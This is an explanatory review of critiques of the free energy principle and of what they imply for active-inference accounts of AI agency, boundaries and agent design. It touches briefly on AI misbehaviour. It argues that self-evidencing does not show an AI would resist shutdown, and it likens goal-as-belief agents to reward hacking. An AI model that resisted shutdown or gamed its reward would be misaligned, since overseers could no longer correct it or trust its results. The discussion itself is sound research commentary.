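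*On Bayesian Mechanics* still assumes the division into four groups and the sparse coupling between them. It argues that without sparse coupling one could not speak of separate things, as in a gas where everything affects everything else. This is a reason to restrict the principle to systems with such a structure, but it does not show that cells or brains have it exactly.

The word "inference" also gets its meaning from a definition. *On Bayesian Mechanics* defines the belief q as the conditional distribution of external states given the states of the particle, which comprises the inside and its blanket. This definition makes the divergence term in the free energy zero, so free energy equals surprisal. It does not establish that the inside carries the belief. In the three-variable example, x keeps only a fading trace of past values of s, while the new blanket consists of the entire path.

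Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, a comment on the "Path integrals" paper, observe that much of that paper's argument relies on generalised coordinates. These describe a system at each moment by its position, velocity, acceleration and further derivatives, which together approximate a short stretch of its path. The white noise in the original equations makes paths too jagged to have a velocity, so this description needs smoother noise. Smoother noise is often realistic for physical systems, but assuming it makes the path version a different derivation from the original.

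### The critics' reply

Aguilera and colleagues answered the comments in March 2023, in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics*. They now described the field as a group of technical theories and said their article had addressed one of them, the "approximate Bayesian inference lemma". *On Bayesian Mechanics* derives this lemma from the steady-state version of the principle, so the critique does not automatically apply to the path version.

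The original article was less restrained than the reply, describing problems "threatening the viability" of the principle. It also treated the 2019 and 2020 papers as the principle's latest formulation, which was reasonable when the preprint appeared in 2021. In the reply, the critics put more weight on method, and saw their main contribution, apart from the technical review, as showing the value of testing such theories on specific models. One of the critics, Beren Millidge, also co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics* with Friston, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Heins. The journal version of that paper appeared the following month.

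## What follows for active-inference accounts of agency in AI

Writers on AI use Friston's ideas to argue that any system that persists behaves as if it infers, to define an agent's boundary, and to build agents. The failed steps in the derivation most weaken the argument about persisting systems. They affect the definition of a boundary only if it requires a Markov blanket at a single moment, and they barely affect the methods for building agents.

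### Does every lasting system infer?

If the free energy principle holds for anything that persists, it holds for an AI system of any design. Its supporters also call persisting things "self-evidencing", meaning that they act to stay in their typical sensory states, which can be read as gathering evidence for their own existence. This description also fits a thermostat, so it cannot show that an AI system would protect itself or resist a shutdown.

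Two posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, debate whether such a general description is useful. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology. He says some proponents accept this, including Friston and Beren Millidge, one of the four critics. Any theorem is a tautology in the same sense, so Byrnes asks whether this one is useful. Physicists often use Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, to solve practical problems. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about how the brain computes that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

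Byrnes offers a quiz about a thermostat, asking what happens if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater starts. He bets that people who think of the thermostat as a feedback controller will answer easily, and that people who think of it as "predicting" a constant temperature will struggle. He also objects to sentences such as "to minimise free energy, the agent learns a model of its environment", because the principle would also apply to an organism in a perfectly uniform environment, which would need no such model. He does not object to the hypothesis that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, because that could turn out to be false.

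Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, argues that the principle is useful because it is general. He wrote that nobody knew whether the first artificial general intelligence would be a reinforcement learner, a transformer or a swarm, or how its design would change afterwards. In his view, a language based on physics would let people discuss its goals and agency whatever its design. He also points to DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They used ideas from active inference to design the feedback, and reported apparent learning within five minutes. The experiment supports a hypothesis about neurons, but it doesn't test whether every persisting system performs inference.

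The results of Aguilera and colleagues count against both sides. Byrnes concedes too much when he treats the principle as true by definition. In its steady-state form, it makes a claim about systems with a perception-action interface, and that claim does not hold for most of the linear ones. Byrnes suggests that when someone says the principle implies that organisms do X, we should look for a very simple system that persists without doing X, and the critics in effect did this. His charge of tautology fits the path version better, because there the belief about the outside is correct by definition.

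Leventov's argument is much weaker for the steady-state version. To know whether an AI of unknown design has a blanket and the right solenoidal flow, one would have to know how its parts interact, which the general language was supposed to make unnecessary. The path version requires only the interface and independent noise. Software may meet that condition better than a cell does if all its contact with the world passes through known inputs and outputs, but then its engineers already know where the interface is. The equations also describe continuous variables with smooth noise, whereas a language model processes discrete pieces of text.

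The phrase "based on physics" also needs care. Friston's papers often compare the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle, from which one can derive the equations of classical mechanics. *Forced Friends* (2024) concludes that the two principles apply to different sets of systems and share only the form of their equations.

Leventov doubts that the free energy principle is a theory of agency. In the path version, the path of the internal states encodes a belief about the external path over the same period. An agent that plans needs beliefs about the future, and he finds the step from the first kind of belief to the second unconvincing. He prefers to call active inference a theory *inspired by* the principle, whose assumptions about goals need separate justification.

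### "Strange" particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues try to say which systems look like agents. They call a system together with its blanket a particle, and sort particles by three properties:

- An active particle has active states, and an inert one has none. Since nothing inside an inert particle can affect the outside, no observer could tell whether it infers.
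- A conservative particle is large enough for noise to average out almost completely, so it follows its path of least surprisal. Noise visibly disturbs a dissipative one.
- A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not influence its internal states directly. In an ordinary particle they do.

The inside of a strange particle can register its own actions only through their effects on the senses. For instance, a robot that kept no record of its motor commands would have to use its camera to work out that its arm had moved. They write that such a particle looks as if it infers both its own actions and the state of the world, and as if it chooses actions expected to have low cost and yield much information. They suggest that strange particles "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour".

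The definition of a strange particle seems to admit much simpler things, such as a thermostat with a dial that moves smoothly. The room warms a sensor, the sensor turns the dial, the dial sets the heater and the heater warms the room. The heater affects the dial only through the sensor, and noise hardly matters, so the thermostat has the causal structure of a strange particle even though it doesn't plan anything.

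A language model raises a different problem, because it reads its own output. If its output text is an active state, that text influences the internal states directly and the model is an ordinary particle. If one counts the window of text it reads as a sensory state, the output influences the internal states only through that sensory state, and the model is wired like a strange particle. The classification of the same model therefore depends on how one labels its parts.

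### What "as if" means

Friston and colleagues say only that a particle *looks as if* it infers, because an observer can measure the blanket but not what lies behind it. This reason does not apply to AI, because developers can record every number inside a model as it runs and can therefore investigate whether it contains a prediction of something outside it. They would need to distinguish, as Byrnes does, between two senses of "predict". A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal designed to match a later one, whereas a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it keeps the temperature constant. Byrnes thinks that using one word for both hides the important ability to build models of the world and consult them to plan.

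Friston's *The Physics of 'As If'* has since given the phrase a stronger meaning. It responds to *The Idealized Mind* (2025), in which the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that describing the brain as performing inference requires idealising it. Friston replies that "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence, which allows several interpretations. An astronomer's description of the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity is exact at the scale of orbits, although anyone landing there needs to know about craters. In the same way, he says, inference can be an exact description of the activity of large populations of neurons.

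Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, accepts this but says that the moon's motion is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, by which a ball that rolls down one side of a U-shaped cavity rises to the same height on the other. Friction and air resistance prevent any real ball from doing so, but the law is valid in an idealised model. Kirchhoff does not mean this to discredit Friston.

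The comparison with Galileo's law makes the steady-state version of the free energy principle look better than it is. A ball comes closer to the height Galileo's law predicts as friction falls, so the ideal case is a guide to real ones. In weakly coupled linear systems, the blanket becomes more exact as the couplings weaken, but the sensory states also depend less on what is outside the system. Even when all the conditions hold exactly, the average flow is zero while the most likely state keeps moving. The path version is more like Galileo's law, because a system approaches its path of least surprisal as the noise shrinks. It is therefore a good idealisation of how the system moves, but whether that movement amounts to inference remains open.

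### Where an agent ends

It is often unclear what counts as part of an AI agent, because it may run on many computers, keep notes in files and rely on people for some steps. A Markov blanket is supposed to give a mathematical answer, but Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the term covers two different ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a statistical model that makes the others irrelevant for predicting a chosen one. A "Friston blanket" is a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism.

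Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two research programmes, "inference with a model" and "inference within a model". In the first, a scientist uses a Markov blanket as a tool for describing a system. In the second, the system itself infers and has a literal blanket at its edge. Philosophers and scientists have used the literal reading to settle where minds end and to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating whole. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the mathematics alone supports none of this. Such conclusions need further philosophical premises and rest mostly on them.

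Their article drew 35 published commentaries. *The empire strikes back* (2021) counters that both kinds are simply Markov blankets, one in static statistics and the other in noisy dynamics, and that the principle can be read as a useful description without making claims about what exists. The critics contributed to two of the commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the warning against mixing the two readings but see a continuum between them. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without time or feedback loops, which living systems do not resemble.

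The rarity of blankets matters much more on the literal reading, where the blanket is a chatbot's actual boundary and so has to exist. Someone who only wants to predict the chatbot's replies can assume a blanket and drop the assumption if the predictions fail.

#### Critch's leaky boundaries

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, wanted a definition for AI safety problems such as containment (keeping an AI from affecting the world except through chosen channels) and corrigibility (building an AI that accepts correction). He divides the world into the same four groups as Friston and asks how much information crosses the boundary from one moment to the next. With x′ for the next value of x, and I(A; B | C) for the information that B gives about A once one knows C,

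infiltration = I(x′, a′; y | x, a, s)

exfiltration = I(y′, s′; x | y, a, s).

One then averages each over time or takes its maximum. Both are zero if the boundary is perfect, but Critch only requires them to be small.

The three-variable example, in which s drives both y and x, shows how this differs from a Markov blanket in a steady state. In that example s is not a blanket, but the next value of x depends only on the present x and s, plus noise. Given those two values, y adds no information about the next x, so the infiltration is zero. The exfiltration is zero for the same reason. Critch therefore measures how close a system comes to having a perception-action interface. Aguilera and colleagues accept that systems can have such an interface, and their results on blankets do not count against his measure.

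Critch adds that a living system makes decisions that keep this arrangement going. To respect a boundary is then to act in accordance with the decisions of whoever is inside. Two single-celled organisms that both open their membranes to exchange DNA don't violate each other's boundaries, even though DNA crosses them. Critch noticed the similarity to active inference but rejects its central assumption. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything, and that they exist because they preserve themselves as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise.

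His measure also has a weakness, because it depends on which histories one includes. For example, a pattern that drifts alone through an empty simulated world will show almost no infiltration, because nothing is there to enter it.

#### Agents that move

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose each variable in a model represents a small region of space and time. A blanket is then a fixed set of these regions. If an agent turns left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set will enclose the agent and only the agent. A model could instead have a variable that follows the agent wherever it goes, but whoever builds that model has already identified the agent and doesn't need the blanket to find it.

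John Wentworth answered that a blanket need not be a fixed set of variables in the model. It can be any quantity that, once known, makes the inside and outside independent. Demski took this to include quantities that follow the agent, such as the temperature of its skin, and withdrew the argument in its original form. He still worried that such quantities may not fit into a causal model of the underlying physics, and that without such a model it is hard to tell inputs from outputs. Demski's argument concerns exact blankets that extend over time, so the steady-state results don't settle it. He also noted that Critch cares about approximate boundaries and perhaps should not have called them Markov blankets.

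#### Finding agents in data

In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke tried to apply such a definition. He simulated simple agents in a shared environment and ran an algorithm on their unlabelled data. The algorithm grouped variables that carried information about one another, then tested whether each group's next inside state was independent of the next outside state, given the group's present inside and blanket states. Zarncke allows a small dependence, because a perfectly sealed agent could neither learn nor communicate.

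The algorithm soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also counted separate solar panels as one agent if they all responded to the sun in the same way. These are serious problems for applying the method to AI, where copies of one model may work side by side and exchange messages constantly. Zarncke says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, goes further and treats the blanket as a matter of degree, assigning each point in space a number from 0 to 1 for how well its local surroundings separate inside from outside.

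Even a perfect boundary would not be enough to identify an agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post from the MATS training programme for AI safety research, points out that a rock has a clearer and longer-lasting boundary than an animal. DeepMind (2022) proposed a definition that avoids this problem by not using Markov blankets. Under it, a system is an agent if it adapts its behaviour when someone changes how its actions affect the world, which a rock does not do. Experimenters can test for this directly.

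### Active inference as a way to build agents

A programmer who builds an active-inference agent writes down a model of how hidden states produce observations, and specifies how probable each observation would be if things went as the agent prefers. The agent updates its beliefs by lowering variational free energy, and picks the action with the lowest expected free energy:

G = expected cost − expected information gain.

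The penalty for an observation is minus the logarithm of its preferred probability. Suppose an agent prefers food with probability 0.9 and no food with probability 0.1. The penalty is then 0.105 for food and 2.303 for no food. The agent can open one of two boxes. The first has food half of the time, at random. The second either always has food or never does, and the agent doesn't know which.

| | Chance of food | Expected cost | Expected information gain | G |
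|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box that fills at random | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Box that is always full or always empty | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The agent opens the second box because it will learn something that helps it later. An agent that considered only the immediate chance of food would have no reason to prefer either box.

This calculation does not involve a steady state, solenoidal flow or a Markov blanket. The beliefs are numbers that the program stores and updates, so nobody has to prove that the system behaves as if it had them. This is why Aguilera and colleagues could write that active-inference models do not "entirely depend" on the mathematics they criticise. They had built such models themselves, and they cite their own papers on reinforcement learning through active inference and on bacteria that learn just enough about their world to act in it.

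Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley continued to work on active inference after co-writing the critique. They, Friston and Conor Heins are among the developers of AXIOM (2025), a game-playing system from the company VERSES. AXIOM represents a scene as a set of objects, learns how they move and collide, and plans by expected free energy. According to its developers, it masters simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps of play, without the gradient-based training that neural networks need, and usually scores higher than DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement-learning system. The developers designed the games themselves, and the games suit a system that assumes a world of separate objects. The results support this combination of model and objective, but they don't depend on the free energy principle being true.

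Without the derivation, active inference loses the special authority it drew from the free energy principle. If every persisting system minimised free energy, an engineer who chose that objective would be copying the only method found in nature. Without that result, it is one objective among several, and engineers have to judge it by its performance. Leventov replies that active inference is more general, since it includes a common form of reinforcement learning as a special case, but this generality does not make it better at any particular task. He also expects active inference to fail as a complete theory of agency for a reason unrelated to the critique, namely that most thinking systems cannot combine all their beliefs into a single consistent set of probabilities.

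AI safety researchers mostly use active inference more loosely. The MATS post deliberately omits the mathematics and treats a goal as a strong expectation that an agent can fulfil by acting. For example, someone who expects to be successful can apply to a prestigious university or decide that its courses were never interesting. The post compares the second response to reward hacking, in which an AI achieves a high score without doing what its designers wanted. This warning is useful to anyone who encodes an agent's goals as beliefs, and it holds whether or not physical systems such as cells and rocks perform inference.

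In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit discusses a paper that applies active inference to language models. The paper describes them as atypical active-inference agents because they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. Models that run commands and read the output now have such a loop, at least within a session. Whether they also act to make their predictions come true depends on how developers train them.

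Byrnes objects that changing one's predictions to fit the world and changing the world to fit one's predictions require different learning methods. After a wrong prediction, the learner sees the right answer, but after a bad action it doesn't see which action would have been better. Developers of language models use both methods, usually first training a model to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for what its outputs achieve. The first stage literally lowers surprisal, but it doesn't reward the model for making the world more predictable. Any tendency to do so would have to come from the later training or from how the model generalises, and researchers can test for it there.
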